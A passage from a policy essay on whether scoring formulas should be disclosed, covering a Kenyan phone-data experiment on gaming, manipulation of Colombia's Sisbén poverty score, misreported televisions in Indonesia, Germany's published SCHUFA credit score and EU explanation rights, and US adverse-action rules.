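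A more troubling check in the 2026 appendix leaves out participants whom the app had earlier rewarded for changing one of the rule's inputs, since they might have been unusually practised at it. The adjusted rule still beats the standard one when both are disclosed, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. But the standard rule's error under secrecy is now $5.12, higher than under disclosure, so the cost of disclosure disappears. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of 45 cents, so this is weak evidence that disclosure does no harm, but it makes the 23% less secure than its own standard error suggests. The adjusted rule's advantage under disclosure is the more dependable finding.

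Secrecy seems to have worked mainly because people guessed wrong about what the formula rewarded. Among participants who did not see the formula, 39% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75% among those who saw it. For example, when the app offered a reward for looking like a high earner, participants without the formula appeared to send more texts, although the formula deducted money for texts. The individual estimates for that target are too imprecise to confirm this. A wrong guess can harm the participant without helping the firm, because it still changes the data.

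The model was better at ranking rules than at predicting how badly each would do. It predicted that disclosure would push the standard rule's error to $7.78 across all targets, far above the actual $4.64. For the adjusted rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Before publishing anything, a firm could therefore estimate fairly well what it would lose by publishing an adjusted rule, at least if its applicants behaved like these participants. It would probably overestimate the harm from publishing its current rule.

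These predictions depend on how much gaming ability varies between people, which the researchers had to set partly by judgement. Before the final phase, they chose a value large enough to make the adjusted rule meaningfully different from the standard one. They later checked this value against behaviour and mostly kept it. Without any unexplained variation in gaming ability, the model predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody would change their behaviour.

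### Learning the costs without an experiment

To use this method, a lender would have to measure how hard it is for its applicants to change each input. Björkegren and colleagues did this by paying more than a thousand people to change their phone use, one input at a time, over several months. A lender could instead vary its rule at random among real applicants, but the experiment would give some of them worse terms. The lender would also have to repeat the measurements when conditions changed, for instance if phone companies cut call prices.

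A survey is cheaper than an experiment. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how a typical Kenyan would respond to various rewards. The predictions correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations of disclosed rules for income, a rule based on the survey still reduced the error from the standard rule's $3.88 to $3.64, while a rule based on the experiment reduced it to $3.59. For intelligence, the survey gave no improvement.

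Dropping the inputs that are easiest to change also did well. When the researchers restricted the standard method to the half of the inputs that are hardest to change, the simulated error for income was $3.60, a cent above the adjusted rule's. For intelligence the difference was about two cents. They used the measured costs to decide which inputs to drop, but a lender might guess many of these correctly without an experiment, since some inputs, such as texts, are obviously easy to change. The full method is worth more where the inputs that predict best are also the easiest to game, as in the example with texts and calls.

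### Weekly rewards and real loans

The researchers fixed each participant's target before they offered the reward, so she could not become a better match for it by changing her phone use. For example, making more calls this week does not raise the income she reported when she joined. Every response that raised her score was therefore gaming, and the experiment cannot show how much disclosure would help if some inputs were productive.

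The performance measure also excludes what participants spent on gaming, so the 9.3% is a loss to the firm and does not directly measure welfare.

Rewards also differ from loans in a way that probably affects accuracy. Every participant could keep the money, whereas a borrower who intends to repay gains only the use of it for a few weeks. A borrower who does not intend to repay gains the whole sum, so with real loans the people the lender most wants to refuse may have the strongest reason to game the rule. Simulations in the appendix show how much a similar pattern can affect accuracy, although their groups differ in gaming ability and not in what they stand to gain. When gaming was easier for the people the rule should favour, it reduced the standard rule's average squared error from 24.6 to 20.5. When gaming was harder for them, the error rose to 80.1 under the standard rule, compared with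 29.5 under the adjusted rule.

The stakes were also small. The average payment under disclosure was about $4, close to the $4.80 that Björkegren and colleagues give as the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, but most of it did not depend on gaming. Under the standard rule for income, ten extra calls earned about six cents. The model predicts that a typical participant would send 11 fewer texts and make one more call, raising her payment by about five cents. Such small rewards probably help explain why disclosure had little effect on the accuracy of that rule. Many lenders and employers, however, use a cut-off, so a few points can decide whether an applicant near it gets the loan or job at all.

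Each challenge lasted only a week. With more time, people could learn from friends, buy advice or use software that sends texts for them, and a disclosed rule might lose more accuracy than it did here. But a secret rule would also leak over time, as the lender with the 30 SIM cards discovered. The experiment compares disclosure with a secret rule that participants had little chance to work out. It is easier to see how far people go to change their answers in government poverty programmes, where a score decides several years of support.

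## Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

Governments in poorer countries often cannot check what a household earns, because most people there work informally and pay no income tax. Many instead use a method called proxy-means testing. Interviewers go door to door asking about schooling, housing and possessions, and a formula turns the answers into a score that predicts how poor the household is. Unlike the app in Kenya, which recorded phone use itself, this method relies on what households say. A household can lie, and whoever enters its answers into a computer can change them.

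### How Colombia scored households

Colombia began scoring households in 1994 with an index called Sisbén. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examine the records of about 18 million people in urban areas up to 2003. The score ran from 0 for the poorest to 100 and was based on about 24 questions on utilities, housing, education, and family make-up and income. An urban family with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance. After 2002 the score also decided who could get other benefits, such as food for the elderly and help with education costs.

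The central government wrote the questionnaire and the software that calculated the score. Municipalities scheduled the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet. Officials who ran the software could in principle have worked out by trial and error which answers gave a low score, but the pamphlet made this much easier.

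### How bunching reveals manipulation

In a large population, the number of households changes gradually from one true score to the next, so about as many should have 47 points as 48. The two groups live in much the same way and differ only in their right to benefits. If far more households have 47 points than 48, somebody has probably aimed for the cut-off. Economists call this bunching. The table shows an invented example.

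| Score | Households, true scores | Every household understates its score by 3 points | Someone who knows the formula lowers half of the scores from 48 to 50 by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 940 | 1,000 | 1,440 |
| 46 | 960 | 1,020 | 1,470 |
| 47 | 980 | 1,040 | 1,500 |
| 48 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 500 |
| 49 | 1,020 | 1,080 | 510 |
| 50 | 1,040 | 1,100 | 520 |

Households that don't know the formula can still guess that looking poor will help them qualify. If they all understate their scores by 3 points, 3,060 of them qualify wrongly, but the number of households still rises smoothly across the cut-off. Someone who knows the formula can lower just the scores that would otherwise be too high to qualify. Only 1,530 households then qualify wrongly, but the number of households drops from 1,500 just below the cut-off to 500 just above it. Bunching is therefore a sign that someone could predict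 scores, but a smooth distribution doesn't prove that people were honest.

In the Colombian records, Camacho and Conover find no clear jump at 47 before 1998. A sharp jump appears within about a year of the pamphlet and grows until 2003. Before the jump appeared, local politicians seem to have used the system differently. Many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews rose steeply around the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. These peaks disappeared after 1998, when people were learning that they needed a low score.

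Three other explanations for the jump fit the evidence less well than manipulation. Camacho and Conover counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no break at 47, so the formula itself does not seem to produce the jump. Colombia's 1999 recession must have made some families poorer, but applying the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, gives smooth distributions. Municipalities might also have interviewed their poorer neighbourhoods last, but the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, and a growing share of poor families would shift the whole distribution without creating a break at exactly 47.

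### Who changed the answers

The jump would look the same whether a household lied, an interviewer helped it, an official altered its record or the family really gave up possessions to qualify. Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most of them matched, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the total. A few municipalities, however, recorded totals that the formula cannot produce.

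The researchers then looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. Households could hardly have arranged this themselves. (Because 31 is so far below the cut-off, these records add nothing to the jump at 47.)

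The link to elections also suggests that politicians were involved. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close. Where competition was one standard deviation higher, the jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger. Competition and the jump were not linked in the preceding six months, or in the same months of the year before. False answers by households would not easily explain this pattern, because families want health insurance whether or not the mayor's party faces a close race. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or their own later careers.

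In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. The 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers are only about a seventh of that total, so it is unclear how many of the other scores were lowered by officials and how many by families. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview.

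Only the families' false answers count as gaming by applicants. When an official alters a record, the applicant may have done nothing and may not know about it. The Colombian case is therefore strong evidence against giving the formula to people who control the data and gain from the results, but much weaker evidence against giving it to applicants, who normally have no access to the database. However, some families may have used the formula too, since a policy note from the Universidad de los Andes describes it as having become public. Households can also cause bunching on their own. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) find a lot of it at a benefit threshold in Georgia's national welfare programme and attribute it to households.

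It is also uncertain how much harm the lowered scores did. People with 47 points were poor too, with a monthly income of about $49 per family member, adjusted for local prices. Camacho and Conover accept that manipulation could have increased welfare if the extra recipients were in need, but they think it was probably wasteful if families got benefits because of their political connections.

### Secrecy and tighter records

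The government responded in 2003 with a second version of Sisbén, which had a different questionnaire and a secret formula. It also issued guidelines that limited interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Secrecy did not end false answers, since a family could guess, without knowing the formula, that it should look poor. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals under the second version.

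A presentation by Pabon compares the four versions of the index. In the fourth, interviewers use mobile devices instead of paper, scan identity cards and record the location of each home. Municipalities report changes to a central database daily instead of monthly. This system should make it much harder to enter 45,000 invented interviews in one day, even for an official who knows the formula.

Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation, has criticised the fourth version. In Karisma's report *Experimenting with poverty*, López and Castañeda (2020) object to a 2016 decision to have the index predict each household's capacity to generate income. They see it as a sign of the government's interest in experimenting with poor people's data. Karisma's *El SISBÉN IV, ciudadanía y redes sociales* (2022) examines the public confusion the new system has caused. These objections concern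 respect and mistakes more than gaming. A family can easily check whether its record lists the right number of rooms, but it can hardly contest a prediction of its earning capacity without knowing how the prediction works.

### A question about televisions in Indonesia

The Colombian records can't show whether families also bought less in order to qualify. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Indonesia, where the government interviewed 25 million households for its 2015 poverty census. Interviewers in randomly chosen provinces asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, while those in the other provinces asked how many rooms the home had. A separate random draw decided whether they asked about SIM cards or the type of toilet.

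The government has never published its formula, and it did not use the answers to the new questions. Households knew neither fact, but they had heard at village meetings that the census would help decide who got benefits. Most questions are repeated from one census to the next, so a family could expect owning a television to count against it for years.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked about the same possessions in all provinces. The share of households that reported owning a television was 1.7 percentage points lower in provinces where the census had asked about televisions than in other provinces. Only about 11% of households reported owning one, so the share was about 15% lower in relative terms. The difference had disappeared a year later, and the census questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no clear effect in either year.

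Banerjee and colleagues then looked at retailers' sales figures, which cover 85% to 90% of the market for large flat-screen televisions. If the reported decline in ownership had been real, sales in those provinces would have had to fall by 61% in the six months after the census. They found no fall, and their preferred estimate rules out a fall of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the decline was therefore in what households reported rather than in what they owned. Phone company records show no clear change in the number of SIM cards either, although those estimates are less precise.

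Televisions may have been a special case because they affect the score more than the other items and are easy to hide. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that an owner who denied having a television could often raise her chance of benefits by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. She could also cover it with a cloth when the interviewer arrived, but the interviewer would probably see a toilet while walking through the rooms. They describe this explanation as speculative, but it fits the results.

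The experiment tests a limited kind of disclosure. An interviewer who asks about televisions reveals that they may be an input, but not their weight or the cut-off. A family can respond without knowing the weight, as Maria did when she copied terms into her résumé. Publishing the weights might lead more people to lie, or let some of them see that one particular purchase would end their benefits. The experiment also measures false answers in a later survey that did not affect benefits. Families may have lied more often in the census, where they had more to gain.

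### Checking the facts instead of hiding the formula

People have less reason to change their behaviour when they can more easily change the record of it. Indonesian families who wanted to seem poorer could keep a television and deny owning one. The Kenyan participants could not misreport their texts, so they sent more. Banerjee and colleagues mention an older example, the window taxes of England and Scotland. Tax collectors could count windows from the street, so owners boarded them up. Banerjee and colleagues also suggest that simple rules, such as an early rule of the charity GiveDirectly that selected households with thatched roofs, may distort behaviour more than complex ones.

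If interviewers could reliably detect hidden televisions, fewer families would lie about owning one, but some might stop buying them. Verification works best for inputs that are easy to check and hard to change, such as the number of rooms in a house. The government can give less weight to inputs that are easy to hide.

Checks on officials avoid this drawback because they don't change families' incentives to buy things. Hiding the formula from applicants also does not stop an official who knows it from manipulating scores. A monthly search for repeated answers would have found the 45,000 identical scores almost immediately, and an auditor could revisit a random sample of homes. Camacho and Conover could recalculate the scores only because they had the formula. If a government publishes it, outside researchers and journalists can run the same test whenever they can get the anonymised records.

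Colombia has recently tried to rely far more on verification. In July 2026 it started to move from Sisbén to an income register that compares data from 47 public bodies (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026, *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*). The government also planned to consider money received through payment apps such as Nequi (Sanchez, 2026, *¿Recibe dinero por Nequi?*). A family can't easily falsify such records, but it can ask to be paid in cash. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it on Colombia, in which targeted benefits affected whether people chose formal or informal work.

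Accurate records can also misrepresent income, for example when a relative sends money for a shared bill. Erazo Velasquez (2026), in *Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén*, reports that about half of the families receiving two major cash benefits risked losing them under the new register. The planning department received more than 112,000 complaints and requests in August alone. In September it was preparing a decree to keep Sisbén until 31 July 2027 while it recalibrated the register. But the timetable remained unclear, and Rodríguez Sánchez (2026), in *RUI*, still gave 31 October 2026 as the end of the transition.

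Some of the complaints presumably came from families who had qualified under Sisbén only because of false answers. But families could look up their new classification on a government website from 1 August, before they lost any benefits, and this probably helped expose the problem in time.

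## Germany's published credit score

Colombia's government made its poverty formula secret after officials had misused it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, has moved in the opposite direction. It long kept its scoring formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation, according to the technology site Basic Thinking (2022). On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a credit score that people can calculate themselves using published inputs and weights.

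SCHUFA is a private company, but few adults in Germany can avoid it. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, reports that the company stores data on about 68 million people and that about 11,000 firms can request this data, including banks, phone companies and online shops. Someone with a low score may pay more for a loan or be unable to get a loan, a phone contract or a flat.

### Calculating a score by hand

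SCHUFA's new score is the sum of the points for twelve criteria, on a scale that SCHUFA gives as 100 to 999. Lena, an invented 28-year-old, has always paid her bills. She has had a bank account for ten years, opened another at a different bank this spring, and moved to her current flat eight months ago. Twice in the past year, an online shop made an inquiry, which is a request for someone's credit record, to SCHUFA before letting her pay by invoice.

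| Criterion | Possible points | Lena's situation | Lena's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | Eight months | 6 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0 to 36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | One | 82 |
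| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | Two | 71 |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 0 to 66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0 to 61 | No loan | 61 |
| Credit status (open or repaid instalment loan) | 0 to 19 | Never had a loan | 9 |
| Mortgage | 0 to 55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check by a bank or other firm | 0 to 38 | Done | 38 |
| Total | 100 to 999 | | 706 |

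According to Expatica, a website for people who move abroad, a score from 709 to 775 counts as good and one from 642 to 708 as acceptable. Lena's score is therefore acceptable, three points short of good.

SCHUFA calculates no score for minors, people about whom it has too little data, or people with an unpaid default. In the last case, it tells the firm about the default instead. A bill counts as a default only if it is undisputed and still unpaid after at least two written reminders, among other conditions. Once the person has paid, she gets 100 points for this criterion, then 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA stores the settled default for three years, so she presumably gets the full 264 after that.

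### Inputs that people can improve, game or only wait for

The table sorts the twelve criteria by how an applicant is most likely to respond to them. The points at stake are the difference between the most and the fewest points an applicant can get for a criterion, which is 164 for payment defaults.

| Main way to gain points | Criteria | Points at stake | Points Lena lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Payment defaults, new instalment loans, longest remaining term, newest revolving credit line | 327 | 0 |
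| Gaming | Account and card inquiries, inquiries from outside banking, credit status, identity check | 273 | 73 |
| None in the short run | Oldest bank contract, oldest credit card, current address, mortgage | 299 | 220 |

Paying bills on time, which earns the most points, and borrowing less are usually real improvements. But people can also gain some of the points for borrowing by gaming the score. SCHUFA advises people to take out one large loan instead of several small ones. Three small loans within a year earn no points for new loans, while a single loan earns some, even if the total debt is the same.

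SCHUFA uses applications for accounts and cards as a proxy for default risk because, it explains, people who make many of them default more often. It counts all such applications within 28 days as one, which serves the sensible purpose of letting people compare offers without a penalty. But the rule also rewards timing. An applicant who asks for three credit cards within four weeks gets 82 points, whereas one who asks for the same cards in three different seasons gets none, even though the first is no more likely to repay. SCHUFA itself recommends bundling applications in this way.

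Lena has less control over inquiries from outside banking. SCHUFA explains that each company decides whether to inquire, and may do so because the customer is new or the order is large. She can avoid some inquiries by paying in advance. One fewer inquiry would have raised her score by 28 points to 734, comfortably in the good class, without changing her ability to pay.

Lena could also buy a sofa in instalments, repay the loan and wait until the loan is more than a year old. SCHUFA gives 19 points for a repaid instalment loan and 9 to someone who never had one, so she would end up with 716 points if nothing else changed. Borrowing money she doesn't need would cost her interest and lower her score in the meantime. A lender would learn something from the repayment, but probably not much if she borrowed only to be seen repaying.

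The identity check is a harmless case. Opening a bank account is normally enough to get the 38 points, and most adults already have them.

The remaining criteria depend mainly on time. SCHUFA gives no points for the first seven months at an address, 63 in the tenth year and 94 after 20 years, because people who have recently moved have payment difficulties more often. If Lena had stayed in her parents' home, where she had lived for 20 years, she would have 794 points instead of 706, which would put her in the top class with the same income and payment record. She can now raise her score only by waiting. After a little more than a year in the flat, she will move up a step, which is worth about six points if the steps are roughly equal. That alone would probably make her score good.

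Most people can't take out a mortgage just to raise their score, but SCHUFA gives the same 55 points to someone who guarantees another person's mortgage. If Lena guaranteed her brother's, her score would rise to 761, even though she might one day have to pay his debt as well. SCHUFA justifies the points by saying that people with mortgages or such guarantees default less often. That may be less true of people who sign a guarantee to get the points than of those who had one before the points were public.

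Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, lists explainability, transparency, fairness and "influenceability" as the principles behind the new score. Someone who has paid late or borrowed too much can influence the score in a useful way. But Lena already has every point she could gain by improving, and the 293 points she lacks depend on time, a mortgage and tactics.

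Lena can still use the published points to avoid a mistake, such as applying for a first credit card to build a credit history. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a card and none during the first six months of having one. If the application also counted as a second inquiry, she would lose another 38 points and fall to 644. A year later the card would bring 23 points, one fewer than having no card, and it would bring 59 only after five years. Lena can look up these effects before she applies, whereas participants in the Kenyan experiment who did not see the formula often changed their phone use in the wrong direction.

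### Whether age counts

Sources disagree on whether an applicant's age affects the new score. Huertas lists "the age of the consumer" among the twelve criteria. Jäger reports that SCHUFA says age, origin, sex and name do not count.

An applicant's age does not count toward SCHUFA's published score. Age is not among the published criteria, and by SCHUFA's own figures the maximum points for those criteria add up to exactly 999, the top of the scale, which leaves no points for anything else. The confusion may come from SCHUFA's older scores for particular industries, for which it lists the date of birth among the data it can use. According to Huertas, firms can go on using the older scores until the end of 2028, so a lender may still refuse someone partly because of her age.

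Age also matters indirectly under the new score, because a young person cannot have an old contract. A 22-year-old who opened a bank account with an overdraft at 18 gets 23 points for it, while a contract that is at least 20 years old earns 69. An account opened at 16 can count from its opening date, but SCHUFA says many youth accounts have no overdraft and therefore don't count. Even so, two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score in one of the two best classes, according to a SCHUFA figure reported by Jäger. Some of them presumably still live with their parents, which earns them many points for their address.

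### Accuracy and manipulation

According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that the new score predicts defaults very well and that tests by its corporate customers have confirmed this. SCHUFA's published figures show that when the new score replaced the old one, 83% of people stayed in the same class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. The two scores therefore mostly agree, but these figures don't show which predicts defaults better.

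Firms could test the new score from April 2025, almost a year before SCHUFA introduced it for the public. Stegmüller (2026), in *SCHUFA*, reports that the bureau keeps historical payment data for testing it. Tests on such data cannot show how well the twelve inputs will predict defaults once people respond to disclosure by bundling their applications and avoiding payment by invoice. SCHUFA could measure any loss of accuracy by comparing its 2026 predictions with actual repayments, then repeating the comparison for later years.

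The loss from disclosure will probably be smaller than for a résumé score. Banks and other firms supply the data, so an applicant cannot raise her score by misreporting, as a household can in a poverty survey, and must instead change what she does or when she does it. Many of the points also depend on years of history. SCHUFA's old argument for secrecy was therefore weak for much of what is now in the score, and strongest for inquiries.

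SCHUFA has halved the weight of inquiries, from 40% in the score for banks to around 20%. This is consistent with the table, where the two kinds of inquiry account for 216 of the 999 points. SCHUFA attributes the change to the growth of online shopping and comparison portals and does not present it as a defence against gaming. However, models of manipulable inputs also imply that an input should get less weight when it becomes easier to alter.

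The simpler score may be less accurate than the old one. Huertas says the old method used about 250 data attributes and warns that lenders may need other data to distinguish between applicants as finely as before. This gives lenders a reason to buy more than the published score.

### What EU law requires a credit bureau to explain

In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA to keep the weights in its credit score secret. Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have since made that secrecy hard to defend. Both interpret the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

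In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score relies on it heavily. A bank had refused a loan to a person with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. Had the court agreed, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation of the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

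Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what an explanation of an automated credit assessment must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of such an assessment. The court held that the credit bureau must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, but not to give her a complicated formula she could not understand.

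SCHUFA could meet this last standard by telling Lena that one fewer inquiry would have brought her 28 points. This explanation is narrower than a published table of points, and closer to the reasons that US lenders must give when they refuse credit. But Lena would learn exactly which change would have worked, regardless of whether that change is an improvement or gaming.

The court also ruled that a bureau cannot refuse an explanation merely by declaring its method a trade secret. The bureau must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the applicant's right to an explanation and decides how much she may see. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets in advance. A bureau may therefore have to reveal its full method to a judge but not to the applicant or competitors.

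SCHUFA describes its new openness as voluntary, but Huertas notes that commentators think the judgments made greater transparency effectively unavoidable. Both accounts are partly right. The judgments require an understandable explanation for a person who asks, but SCHUFA went further by giving everyone the points before they apply. It could have kept the exact weights private and tried to satisfy the court with individual explanations.

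The legal dispute has continued since SCHUFA introduced the new score. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice considered how much SCHUFA had to tell people about its calculation method, according to n-tv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026). The question matters most in practice for scores whose points SCHUFA has not published.

Since 20 November 2026, credit scoring in Germany has also had a new statutory basis, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), the section makes the requirements for transparency and the choice of data more specific, but people still enforce their individual rights under the EU regulation. The same German law implements the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which entitles borrowers to ask the lender for a clear explanation of an automated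 credit check and for a human review. From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act's own right to an explanation will apply to credit scores that count as AI.

### Complaints about a score that people can calculate

In June 2026 vzbv published an analysis of complaints that consumer advice centres received between March and May. The centres' advisers selected particularly striking cases, so the analysis shows what kinds of problem occur but not how often.

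Many of the complaints came from people whose score had fallen with the changeover although nothing in their finances had changed. When they asked why, some got only general information and others got no reply. Anyone can recalculate the new score, but SCHUFA has not published the points for the old one. Someone in Lena's position can therefore see where her 706 points come from, but not which facts had put her in a better class the year before.

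One man reported a score of 695 despite having more than €300,000 in accessible funds and no debts. Wealth is not among the twelve criteria, so the money could not raise his score. His lack of debt does not explain the result either, because a person without a credit card, an instalment loan or a mortgage can still reach 877 points. If he has no card, he must have lost about 180 points on other criteria, most likely inquiries, his address or the age of his bank contract. He or an adviser can use the published table to find out which, and he can dispute any entry that is wrong.

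Finding an error is easier than getting it corrected. Another man complained about the recorded age of his address, an item worth up to 94 points. He said that SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and that it did not tell him where the wrong information had come from.

Several people objected to the criteria. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that recent moves are statistically linked to payment difficulties. That gives a lender a reason to consider them, but it hardly satisfies someone who moved for a job and pays every bill. Under the old formula, the man could not have objected so precisely, because he would not have known how much a move lowered his score.

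vzbv also found people who felt forced to adapt to the score. They compare banks, electricity suppliers and phone companies to save money, and now worry that switching will cost them points. Some of this caution would be unnecessary if they bundled their inquiries within 28 days. Where it keeps a customer in a more expensive contract, however, she bears a real cost and becomes no better at repaying. The current bank gains a customer who is less likely to leave. Nobody has measured how common this is, but it is the kind of loss that a comparison of default predictions would miss.

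### Undisclosed scores beside the published one

On 30 September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also provides other scores, some of them more complex. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that one is a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that firms get the additional credit data on request. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) calls these scores "invisible" in its headline, and IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) argues that SCHUFA is damaging the trust it had only begun to build.

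SCHUFA denies that it lacks transparency, but its description of the new score gives grounds for the criticism. SCHUFA says that the score applies across banking, telecommunications and retail, and that people and companies now see the same score for the first time. A customer who reads this will probably assume that a lender gets the same information from SCHUFA as she does, but a lender that has also ordered a mortgage score sees a score that she does not.

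The assumption often fails even without special scores. In March 2026 only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers had switched to the new score, and SCHUFA expected half to use it by the end of the year. Jäger reports that banks will not apply it until 2028, though Huertas counts some banks among the early users. Banks also check income and spending themselves. So Lena may see 706 points on her phone while her bank bases its decision on an older SCHUFA score and her salary. For now, the older scores probably leave a bigger gap in the disclosure than the special ones.

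The reports of special scores show that some sorting takes place outside SCHUFA's disclosed rule, but they do not establish that publication caused this. All of SCHUFA's earlier scores were secret, including six for particular industries, so it may have kept a secret mortgage score rather than added one. There are also ordinary reasons for a separate score. A mortgage is much larger than a phone bill and runs for decades, and different facts may predict whether someone will repay it.

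SCHUFA has a motive to keep part of how it sorts applicants secret. It earns money from firms that want to predict defaults. It could satisfy the public with a score based on twelve published inputs and sell a more detailed score to its most demanding customers. The detailed score would become more valuable if applicants learned to game the published one.

Lenders' records would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 mortgage applications from people in the best class of the published score. If it refuses about 10% of them whatever their mortgage score, that score has little effect on who is refused. If it refuses 2% of those with a high mortgage score and 40% of those with a low one, the undisclosed score decides many applications from people in the same published class. To tell whether sorting has moved from the published score to undisclosed ones, an auditor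 would also need to know when firms began using each score. It would be strong evidence of such a move if firms switched to the published score and then started buying special scores, but not if they kept buying the mortgage score as they did before 2026.

A mortgage score that adds facts about the property or the size of the loan would have a plausible separate purpose, but one that mainly restores data SCHUFA removed from the published score, such as date of birth, would undo part of the reform. The auditor could also check whether the special score still improves predictions among people with the same published score. If it does not, lenders gain nothing by paying for a secret score. If the improvement grows from year to year, applicants may be learning to game the published points. SCHUFA already holds much of the payment data needed for this check.

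Under the 2023 judgment, SCHUFA's duties still apply when the score it publishes differs from the one that decides the case. If a bank refuses an applicant mainly because of her mortgage score, she can ask for an explanation of that score. But she must first learn that the score exists, and the court has not defined in general how heavily a lender must rely on a score for this right to apply. A bank that combines several scores with its own data can say that none of them was decisive. If the bank's own software then makes the decision, the bank owes the explanation, but if a loan officer decides after looking at all the numbers, it may be hard to make anyone provide one. In June, vzbv asked whether the new German rules would reliably cover all external credit scores. If lenders had to name every score they used, refused applicants would at least know what to ask about.

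## Reasons for refusal in US consumer credit

When a US lender refuses someone credit, it must tell her the main reasons, but it can keep the scoring formula secret. The applicant learns which facts counted against her, but not how many points she lost for each. This rule dates from the 1970s, long before SCHUFA published its points. Refused borrowers can use the reasons to improve their creditworthiness or to game the score.

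### What a refused applicant learns

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and a lender that must state its reasons will find it harder to hide an illegal one. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that refuses credit has 30 days to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to say what lowered her score, for example late payments, and not just that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does not fix the number of reasons, but it says in its official interpretation that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

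The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties for a lender that relied on a credit bureau's data. The compliance site RegAlert lists several of them. The lender must say who supplied the score and when, tell the applicant how to reach the bureau, and inform her that she can get a free copy of her credit report. She can then check the report for mistakes. She also knows which company's score the lender used, whereas a German borrower may never hear of a special mortgage score. (The Act also covers reports on job applicants, some of whom have begun to sue under it.)

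Giving reasons is harder when the model is complex. Suppose a model refuses people with short credit histories only if they have also paid late recently. Neither fact alone would lead to refusal, so the lender could name either one as the reason. The CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they owed specific reasons however complex their algorithms were. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it warned them against simply ticking the closest reason on a sample form.

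The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It now issues guidance "only where necessary and where doing so would reduce compliance burdens", according to the policy quoted in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers*, which covers a further withdrawal in January 2026. Withdrawing guidance does not change Regulation B, so lenders with complex models must still give specific reasons. But they no longer have current guidance from the bureau on how specific those reasons must be, and an applicant who gets a vague answer has less to cite in disputing it.

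### Which kind of effort pays

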